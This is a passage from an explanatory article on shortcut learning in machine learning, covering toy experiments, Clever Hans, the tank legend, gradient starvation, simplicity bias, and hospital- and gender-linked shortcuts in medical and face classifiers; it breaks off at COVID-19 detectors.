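# Hidden shortcuts in machine learning models and the race and gender bias they carry

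## What a shortcut is and how good accuracy can hide it

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs, called models, that predict answers from past examples without anyone writing the rules by hand. Hospitals use models to look for disease in X-rays, employers use them to rank job applicants, and social networks use them to flag abusive posts. Developers know which examples went into a model and how often its answers are right, but they usually do not know which pattern in the examples it uses. Sometimes it is a pattern they would reject immediately if they saw it, such as a mark that one hospital's technicians leave on their X-rays.

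Researchers call a rule built on such a pattern a shortcut when it works only as long as new data resemble the old. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) did much to popularize the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that many seemingly separate failures of neural networks, the most common family of models today, were the same failure. Some shortcuts only make a model unreliable, but others involve race or sex, which are protected attributes, meaning that law or ethics restricts treating people unequally because of them.

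### Training, testing and what a score leaves out

Developers train a model on examples, each with a label, which is the recorded answer the model has to predict. An X-ray's label might be "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A feature is any property of the input that could help with the prediction, such as a shape, a word, the overall brightness or a mark in the corner. At the start of training, the model's internal numbers are random, and so are its answers. A formula measures how far each answer is from the label, and a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of adjustments, most answers match the labels, but the process never takes into account why a label is correct.

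A model could match its training data perfectly by memorising it, so developers set part of the data aside before training and score the model on that part. They normally split the data at random, so both parts come from the same source and share the same regularities. This same-source test (called "i.i.d." or "in-distribution" in the literature) catches memorising well. It cannot catch reliance on a pattern that runs through the whole collection, because the held-out part has the pattern too. Two rules that give the same answers on the available examples get the same score, however differently they would behave elsewhere. Telling them apart requires a changed-conditions test ("out-of-distribution"), which uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as X-rays from another hospital.

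### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy problem in which the competing rules are easy to see. They drew 4,000 pictures of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. They trained a fully connected network, a basic design in which every pixel has its own connections, on these pictures. It classified the training pictures with 100% accuracy and also did well on new pictures with the same layout. When they tested it on 2,000 pictures in which the shapes could appear anywhere, accuracy fell to 51.0%, close to chance.

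A rule based on position would produce that number. With random placement, about half the stars land in the old star quarters and half in the old moon quarters, so a model that uses position alone is right about half the time. The rule is not simple by human standards, since it labels a shape "star" when its horizontal and vertical offsets from the centre of the picture have the same sign. A person would find shape easier, but *Shortcuts*, a plain-language essay in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, stresses that location and shape both solved the problem in the training pictures, so there was no reason to expect the network to use the one that people prefer.

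The researchers sort decision rules into four sets, each inside the one before. The first contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "star if any pixel is white", which would label moons as stars too. The second contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning they rely on accidents of the training pictures and fail on new ones. The third contains the rules that also pass a test on new pictures from the same source. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all pass, the last because the moons were smaller than the stars. The fourth contains the intended solution, which keeps working when conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that belongs to the third set but not the fourth.

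| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | Random positions | Random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training picture | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by position | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

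Testing a model under changed conditions exposes only the rules that depend on what was changed. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole picture. This design largely prevents it from using position. The network scored 100% on the pictures with random positions, but that score doesn't show whether it used shape or the amount of white. Only a test on pictures with random sizes could settle that.

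Exact definitions are harder to come by than the toy problem suggests. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. Write y for the label and ⊥ for "is independent of". The definition then requires

- in training: not (spurious ⊥ y, given core)
- in deployment: spurious ⊥ y, given core

Under this definition, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but only during training. A model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. The definition suits cases where the core evidence is incomplete, such as a faint shadow on a lung, because an irrelevant mark can then add information. It does not fit the stars and moons. Shape alone determines the label in those pictures, so position adds nothing once the shape is known and does not count as spurious. Yet the network relied on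 position and failed. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition, and this mismatch is one example. The looser definition, a rule that passes the same-source test and fails when conditions change, covers both cases.

A suspicious pattern in a dataset is a reason to examine the model, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the pattern. Researchers call a correlation spurious when a feature goes with the label in the training data but is not a proper basis for the task. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, treats an attribute as a candidate if its presence changes the probability of a label, in symbols P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). Finding out which candidates a trained model relies on takes separate tests. In the toy pictures, for example, both position and the amount of white went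 with the label, but the fully connected network cannot have been counting white pixels, because moving the shapes around would then not have hurt its performance.

### A horse that could count

Psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1904 a horse named Hans was famous in Berlin because his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had apparently taught him to read, count and do sums. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. He could answer new questions, even from people other than his owner, which made a deliberate trick unlikely. His success was like a model's high accuracy on new test data from the same source as its training data.

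In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse Hans by changing one condition at a time. When he held up numbered cards, 98% of Hans's answers were right if the questioner knew the number, compared with 8% if nobody present could see the card. Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans, who was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. Hans was responding to a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when his taps reached the right number.

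An earlier test with blinders had nearly led to the opposite conclusion. The blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. The horse got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which Hans had not seen the questioner, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signal. A test under changed conditions can mislead in this way when it doesn't fully remove the cue.

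### The tank detector

Machine learning teachers have told students a similar story for decades. In Neil Fraser's 1998 version, the Pentagon wanted a neural network that could spot tanks behind trees. Researchers took 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, then trained the network on half of them. It classified the other half perfectly, but its answers on a new set of photographs were random. Eventually someone noticed that all the original tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day and the rest on a sunny one.

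The essayist Gwern Branwen collected versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they differ on nearly everything. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research, reversed the weather in their 1992 version, putting the tanks in sunshine. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, blamed the way a laboratory had developed two rolls of film. Other versions contrast American tanks with Russian ones or real tanks with plywood ones, or describe robot tanks in the Gulf War that fired at everything. Some describe a different fault, overfitting, in which the network fails on held-out pictures from the same source.

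None of the versions leads back to a first-hand report. Gwern did find a real project, in which Laveen Kanal and a colleague at the company Philco-Ford worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Their 1964 paper mentions no such failure, and related reports from the project describe a processing step that removes overall brightness. The Army liked the work enough to classify the final reports. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk on a tank-detecting network about half a century earlier, where he stood up and suggested that the network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. Gwern concludes that the failure probably never happened, and that people retelling Fredkin's suggestion began to present it as fact. The missing source is good evidence that the failure never happened. The account of the story's origin is more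 of a guess, since nothing proves that the talk Fredkin heard was about Kanal's project.

The failure can still happen. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman produced it deliberately in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, a post from the company Aligned AI. They took a version of CLIP, an image model already trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures, and fine-tuned it on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The fine-tuned model perfectly separated the 30 training images displayed in the post, but it did not clearly separate 30 images from a collection with a weaker link between tanks and brightness. The post gives no accuracy figures. It shows that a modern pre-trained model can fail in this way, but because the researchers biased the data themselves, it doesn't show how often this happens.

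Gwern disputes how common such failures are. He accepts that dataset bias is real, and one of his examples is better documented than the tank story. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box and therefore one class at a time. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but an analysis showed that it was relying on bubbles in the alcohol. Still, Gwern thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely even out brightness and train on altered copies of each picture, most image models begin with large and varied collections, and people apply them in new settings with considerable success. He cites a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a car recogniser's accuracy fell from 57% on its own collection to 36% on another. That is a real drop, but the recogniser had plainly learned something about cars. He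 argues that if ruinous bias were common, people would describe real disasters instead of repeating the tank fable.

The recreated detector weakens this point somewhat, since extensive earlier training did not protect it. The argument from missing disasters has a larger gap. As Geirhos and colleagues complain, most benchmarks are same-source tests, and a shortcut that nobody's test can expose won't produce an anecdote. A model's average accuracy can also stay tolerable in a new setting while its accuracy on one group of cases collapses. Better evidence would come from a sample of models in use, chosen without regard to known failures. Researchers would score each model on data from new places and later dates, group by group, and then check whether a shortcut explains any drop. Small drops across the sample would support Gwern's view, while frequent large drops in models with excellent same-source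 scores would be strong evidence against it.

### Four standards for calling a pattern wrong

People mean different things by a wrong pattern, so even perfect tests would not end the argument. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other. Machine learning researchers rarely apply that standard. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, for *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* and found four other standards in use.

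Many papers use relevance as the standard, meaning that a model should use only what bears on the task. Someone then has to define the task. Bell and Wang show a picture from ImageNet, a standard image collection, in which an angler holds up a fish. Its label is "tench", and the angler is irrelevant only because the list of labels has a word for the fish but not for him. Other papers use generalisability, which requires a pattern to hold on unseen data. Taken strictly, this rules out every pattern, since no correlation survives every conceivable change, so researchers have to choose which changes matter. A third standard is that a model should be human-like and use the cues a person would use, which is hard to reconcile with the hope of building systems that outperform doctors. The last standard is harmfulness, and someone has to decide which harms count.

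The standards often agree, but when they conflict, whether a model has a fault depends on which standard is used. Dermatologists sometimes circle a suspicious mole in purple ink, and one commercial classifier rated moles as more likely to be malignant when the ink was there. Ink has nothing to do with the biology of cancer, so the pattern fails on relevance. But Gwern points out that the ink records a doctor's concern, and the pattern may generalise well if doctors everywhere keep using ink in the same way. Other standards conflict in résumé screening. A model that judges applicants as recruiters do is human-like, but Bell and Wang note that it may therefore reproduce the recruiters' prejudices.

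Their example from content moderation matters most for questions of race and gender. Minority groups are the target of much online abuse, so a post that mentions such a group really is more likely to be abusive. A model that uses this correlation will be more accurate on average, in new data as well as old, but it will also flag harmless posts in which people call themselves gay or lesbian. The problem is that these mistakes fall on members of the minority groups, and better generalisation would not fix it because the correlation already generalises.

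### Shortcuts, proxies and unequal errors

The word "bias" covers at least four different faults, which require different evidence. A shortcut is a fault in the rule the model learned, as with the position of the star, and testing the model under changed conditions reveals it.

When developers cannot record what they care about, they often train a model on a proxy label, which is something close to it that they can measure. For example, they may use the cost of a patient's care to stand in for how ill the patient is. The model may then predict cost accurately at every hospital and still rank patients wrongly by illness. Testing it against the same proxy cannot reveal this problem, because the test labels have the same flaw as the training labels.

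A proxy input is a feature that stands in for a protected attribute. Geirhos and colleagues mention an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have fixed it, because the names of women's colleges also revealed applicants' sex. A proxy may keep predicting the label in every setting where it is tested. In that case it is not strictly a shortcut, and the objection to using it is legal or ethical.

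A model can have different error rates for different groups without using a shortcut. A voice assistant may misunderstand some accents because it was trained on too few examples of them, without using accent as a clue to anything. Geirhos and colleagues also count the neglect of small groups as a shortcut strategy, which stretches the term. An ordinary test, on data from the same source as the training data, already shows that such a model does badly on the group if someone scores that group separately.

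One system can have several of these faults. Amazon's tool learned from earlier human decisions, so its label was a stand-in for merit whether or not the model used college names. Removing every trace of gender from the résumés would not have changed that label.

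## Why training settles on the easiest pattern

Training rewards any pattern that lowers a model's average error, so a pattern's influence depends on how often it agrees with the label and how quickly the model can learn it. Shortcuts often match the label more consistently than the intended evidence does, and are quicker to learn.

Most classifiers measure error with cross-entropy. If the model gives probability p to an example's recorded label, its error on that example is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and very large when p is close to 0. Training usually adjusts the model's internal numbers by gradient descent. When there are two possible labels, each example pushes the model's output toward its recorded label with strength 1 − p. An untrained model gives each label a probability of about 50%, so every example pushes with a strength of about 0.5. Once the model gives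 the recorded label 99%, the strength falls to 0.01. An example that the model already gets right with high confidence therefore has almost no further influence on training, even if the model gets it right for a bad reason.

### When the background beats the object

Suppose a model has to tell boats from trucks, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. The background, water or road, matches the label in 95% of pictures. The object's shape is often blurred and indicates the right label in only 85%. Suppose also that the two clues are independent given the label. Among boats, for example, the shape is misleading equally often whether the background is water or road.

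The best way to combine such clues is to weight each one by its log-odds, the logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong. That gives log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the background and log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for the shape. When the two agree, their weights add up and the model is about 99% confident. When they disagree, the smaller weight is subtracted from the larger, and the model follows the background with a net weight of 1.21, or 77% confidence. The model's answer therefore always matches the background, and the shape only changes its confidence.

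This rule scores 95% on new pictures from the same source, 50% on pictures with random backgrounds, and 0% on pictures with misleading backgrounds. A model that used shape alone would score 85% in all three cases, so it would do worse than this rule on every same-source test. Training worked correctly when it settled on the first rule, because no other rule based on these two clues has a lower average error on this data.

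### Gradient starvation

The order in which a model learns the clues makes the problem worse. Take a simple model with one weight for the background and one for the shape, both starting at zero. The initial pull on each weight is half the difference between how often the clue is right and how often it is wrong, which is 0.45 for the background and 0.35 for the shape. Now suppose the background weight reaches 2.94 before the shape weight has moved. The pull on the shape weight has then dropped to about 0.07. The shape is as informative as before, but the background has already removed most of the error that learning the shape would have reduced.

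*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Write s for the strength of a feature in the training data and z* for the trained model's response to a feature. Feature i starves feature j if

dz*ⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0,

meaning that a stronger feature i leaves the finished model less responsive to feature j. The paper proves that this happens with cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples. The proof covers a simplified, very wide network with two labels.

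In the two-weight model, starvation only delays the shape weight, which eventually reaches 1.73. In a larger network the effect can last. *Gradient Starvation* shows this with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Neither longer training, a different optimiser, nor several standard remedies for overfitting restored the curved boundary. The paper adds that starvation can be useful, because if the dominant feature also holds in new data, ignoring weaker features protects the model from fitting chance patterns.

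### Which patterns are easy

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes simplicity bias as the tendency of neural networks to learn only the simplest features that solve a task, even when more complex and more reliable ones are present. This bias can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports tests on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. The networks still performed perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled, but dropped to about chance when the simplest one was.

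Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied which cues are simple for networks to learn. They borrowed the idea from a psychological test in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number. Their training pictures showed simple figures whose colour, size, shape and orientation always varied together, so any one of the four was enough to label every picture correctly. They then tested the networks on pictures that mixed the cues, such as the colour of one category with the shape of another, so that each network's answers showed which cue it used.

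All three kinds of network the researchers tested relied far more on colour than on any other cue, and repeating the training from ten random starting points made little difference. Two kinds used only colour, while the third also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. To measure how simple each cue was, the researchers looked for the smallest network that could learn to label the pictures by it. That network needed about 1,200 internal numbers for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that many more settings of a network's internal numbers produce a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. To support this, they took networks that already sorted by shape, size or orientation, disturbed their internal numbers and trained them again. The larger the disturbance,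 the more the networks shifted towards colour.

The researchers repeated the cue test on photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age were equally valid cues. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. When the researchers left ethnicity out, the networks relied most on gender. They think skin colour explains the result, which would fit the preference for colour in the simple figures, but they measured how complex each cue was only for those figures. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' answers, so an unlabelled cue probably played a part. The experiment shows that a network can favour a protected attribute even when the data gives it no advantage over the alternatives, though it doesn't measure how often cues are equally valid in real datasets.

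The easiest pattern may be one that people would not notice. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues split pictures into spatial frequencies, from broad patches of light and dark (low) to fine detail (high). In artificial data, networks were quickest to learn the class with the most distinctive frequencies, whether low or high. In ordinary photographs, a network could recognise a Siamese cat or a container ship from 5% of the frequencies. When the researchers kept only those frequencies in pictures of other things, the network's answers shifted towards cats and ships. Larger networks and common ways of varying the training pictures did not fully prevent this.

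### Waterbirds and blond men

Two image tasks have become standard for measuring the damage. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Their other image task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and asks whether a person's hair is blond. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) gives the share of blonds in the training data as 24.2% among women and 2.0% among men. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group:

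| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Non-blond woman | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Non-blond man | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Blond man | 1,387 |

A model that misclassified every blond man would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on each task in three ways, always minimising average error. The "strong penalty" in the table is a form of regularisation that penalises large weights (the numbers the network learns) to discourage memorising.

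| Task and training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| CelebA, one pass | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, 50 passes | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% |

After one pass through the training data, the Waterbirds network did about as well as a rule that looks only at the background. Its average accuracy was high, but it got almost everything wrong in the worst group. Longer training helped, and the networks learned the exceptions, reaching at least 99.9% accuracy on the training pictures in every group. Much of this gain did not carry over to new pictures. On CelebA, the fully trained network was right less than half the time in its worst group. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation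 Techniques*, by Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, describes the typical mistake as labelling blond men non-blond.

A low score in a small group doesn't prove that the network uses the background or the person's gender, since a group with few examples may simply be hard to learn. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) makes a better-controlled comparison by training four kinds of network on the same birds, once with random backgrounds and once with backgrounds that nearly always matched the bird. On test pictures with random backgrounds, the networks trained with random backgrounds misclassified 0.8% to 2.5%, while those trained with matching backgrounds misclassified 10.9% to 25.3%. Since the birds were the same, the link between bird and background caused the difference. On CelebA, strengthening the link between gender and hair colour raised the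 error from about 6% to about 20%.

### Why more of the same data does not help

If we collected ten times as many boat and truck pictures from the same source, the background would still indicate the correct label in 95% of them and the shape in 85%. The model would estimate the weights 2.94 and 1.73 more precisely, but it would still follow the background whenever the background and shape indicated different labels. The best rule would change only with data in which the background is less reliable or the shape is clearer.

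Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that making a network larger than it needed to be to fit the training data could improve its average accuracy while increasing its errors on minority groups. They attribute this to training favouring solutions that memorise few examples. In Waterbirds, a network that classifies birds by their background has only 240 exceptions to memorise. Discarding examples from the majority groups, which makes the exceptions a larger share of the data, led to low minority error in their experiments.

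More data can reduce reliance on a shortcut in some cases. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear models whose labels depend only on the core feature, plus random noise. They measured reliance on the spurious feature by giving the model the original background with an unrelated object, then checking whether its output still followed the original label. With ample data and no regularisation, this reliance almost disappeared. Unlike in the boats example, the core feature here contains everything the background could reveal about the label, so a model that learns it fully gains nothing from the background.

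In practice, developers use regularisation and choose its strength by same-source accuracy. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the strength with the lowest same-source error lies in a range where more regularisation makes the model rely more on the spurious feature. The CelebA results fit this pattern. The strong penalty raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%, but the researchers also changed the learning rate, so the penalty alone may not explain these changes. Training methods that directly protect the worst group do much better.

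Balancing the groups removes the correlation but not necessarily the gap in performance between them. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a network can favour one group even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, if that group's examples are easier for it to learn.

### What happens inside the network

In the boat example, the background is part of the best available rule. Training can also settle on a shortcut when a perfect rule is available. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. Whether the first two numbers differ always determines the label, but neither number predicts it alone, so the network has to learn how they combine. The shortcut is the third number, which matches the label in most examples.

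They show that the network's response to the third number grows exponentially fast. The network soon becomes confident on most examples, which slows further learning and suppresses the correct rule. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the third number matches the label and 0% where it doesn't. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the correct rule without the third number.

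The theorem applies when the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as d grows. If the share stays fixed, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the correct rule too. It keeps the shortcut, and separate parts of the network handle the two. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* assumes this kind of separation. In its experiments with coloured digits, networks relied on colour early and on the digit's shape later. Random noise in the pictures strengthened the reliance on colour, while smaller batches (fewer examples for each adjustment) weakened it. The paper's theory, too, predicts that small batches favour the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trained in batches and still failed, but their proof requires large batches and very rare exceptions, so the two results don't contradict each other.

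Tsoy and Konstantinov looked for where in a network a shortcut is located. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on data with the misleading link and others on data without it. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. Generally, earlier blocks learned the spurious feature and later ones lost the core feature, but the depth varied by dataset. The networks learned an artificial watermark in fairly early blocks, whereas on CelebA they learned most of the gender link in the fifth block.

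The last block is a single layer that turns the network's internal values into an answer. Training only this layer on data without the misleading link removed 67% to 88% of the extra error in the settings where the link was strongest. The earlier blocks must therefore still have contained much of the information about the bird or the hair, which the last layer was not using. These networks had already been trained on a large general image collection, which probably gave them useful features before they were trained on data containing the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network started from random numbers, so its failure to learn the correct rule at all may be weak evidence about pre-trained models.

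### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks use some real patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the alterations work because they change "non-robust features", which predict the label well in ordinary data but which a tiny change can reverse. Many researchers had regarded such errors as glitches.

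The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" began with pictures altered so that a network gave a wrong answer, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. The researchers relabelled each picture with the wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures alone. The labels would look like nonsense to a person, yet the new network did well on ordinary, unaltered pictures, so it must have learned something about real cats from the alterations. The researchers also removed non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network classify pictures but that small alterations can easily change, from a training set. Networks trained on the result were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

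*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that this explanation does not cover every case. Some adversarial examples use no feature of the data and instead exploit a blind spot in one network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug. This narrows the claim in the title of the 2019 paper, but it doesn't undermine the relabelling experiment, because a network could not learn to recognise cats from a blind spot peculiar to another network.

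At least some of these features are partly visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes tests in which people saw adversarial images and guessed, from a choice of labels, which one a computer had given. They did well above chance on most of the images. But choosing from a list after being told that a machine has labelled the picture is much easier than noticing the pattern unprompted, which a developer looking through a dataset would have to do.

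A non-robust feature is not necessarily a shortcut. It works on new pictures from the same source, and it may work on pictures from other sources. It fails the standard that a model should use the same cues as a person, but whether it stops working when conditions change depends on where it comes from. A pattern in cats' fur would probably still work with a different camera, while a trace left by the original camera would not.

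## Patterns left by the way data were collected

Cameras, scanners, hospitals and the people who write labels can all leave traces in the data they produce. A model can use such a trace as a shortcut when the source of the data correlates with the label. Suppose developers collect X-rays of ill patients from one hospital and of healthy patients from another, and the hospitals use different machines, file formats and markers. A model can then label every X-ray correctly by recognising which hospital it came from.

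The separation doesn't have to be complete. It is enough that the recorded illness is more common at one source. If the signs in the lungs mean the same thing at every hospital, the best estimate for a patient is

odds of illness = odds of illness at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the lungs.

When illness rates differ between hospitals, a model trained to minimise average error benefits from identifying the hospital, even if it can also detect illness in the lungs. The benefit lasts only while the hospitals and their illness rates stay the same.

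### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network trained on X-rays from one hospital would work at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

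The researchers give two likely reasons for the gap. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that turned Mount Sinai's written reports into labels also used a looser standard than the other two sources did, recording pneumonia whenever a radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility.

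They trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and kept the Indiana data for testing. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests combined | Indiana test |
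|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the combined test but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two sources separately. Nearly three-quarters of the ill–healthy pairs in the combined test consist of an ill Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient, and a network can rank those correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, regardless of what the lungs showed, scored 0.861 on the combined test.

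This network still had the highest score of the three in Indiana, so there is no sign that mixing the hospitals made it worse there. But the mixing made the estimate of its quality misleading, because a developer who saw only the combined test would have expected 0.931 everywhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 is 0.745 to 0.885.

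To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, combined test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
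| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on data from Indiana as on data from the same sources it was trained on. As the rates moved apart in either direction, its same-source score rose and its Indiana score fell. This is much stronger evidence than the first comparison, because the hospitals, machines and amount of data stayed the same.

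The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of Indiana ones. They then mapped which parts of the image revealed the hospital. One was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But when they divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have hidden the source. Compton and colleagues (2023) later identified the hospital with 99.6% accuracy from an even smaller area, a patch of eight by eight pixels, as Pirazzi summarises in *Medical AI Is Going Just Great*.

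Shortcuts can also arise in data from a single hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department was useful for predicting it. The researchers found an explanation only after looking through the images by hand. The emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines, and its files were stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive text.

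### Rulers, ink and chest drains

Some patterns come from a doctor's earlier judgement. Dermatologists tend to put a ruler beside a lesion that worries them. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) noticed that their network seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. In their data, lesions photographed with rulers were more often malignant. They gave no figures, so the effect is plausible but not measured.

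Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of the surgical ink mentioned earlier. They gave the commercial classifier three versions of pictures of the same 130 lesions, 107 of them harmless moles and 23 melanomas. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless moles without ink, 54% with ink on the surrounding skin and 3% when the researchers cropped the pictures closely around the lesion. Because the lesions were the same each time, the surroundings must have caused the difference.

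A mark can also lead a classifier to mistake cancer for a benign lesion. In another collection of skin images that Pirazzi describes, coloured calibration patches appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2022) digitally inserted such patches into pictures of malignant lesions, and the classifier misdiagnosed significantly more of them. This error is more dangerous than the one caused by ink because it could lead a doctor to leave a cancer untreated.

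Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a patient already being treated. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two large public collections fell when the test left out images with drains. Testing at a new hospital might not expose this shortcut, because hospitals everywhere use drains. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model that relies on drains can generalise well and still be of little use. The patients who most need a diagnosis have just arrived in the emergency department and have no drain yet.

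### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays had few positive examples. Many took their positive examples from one collection and their negative examples from an older one. Every systematic difference between the two collections therefore matched the label perfectly.

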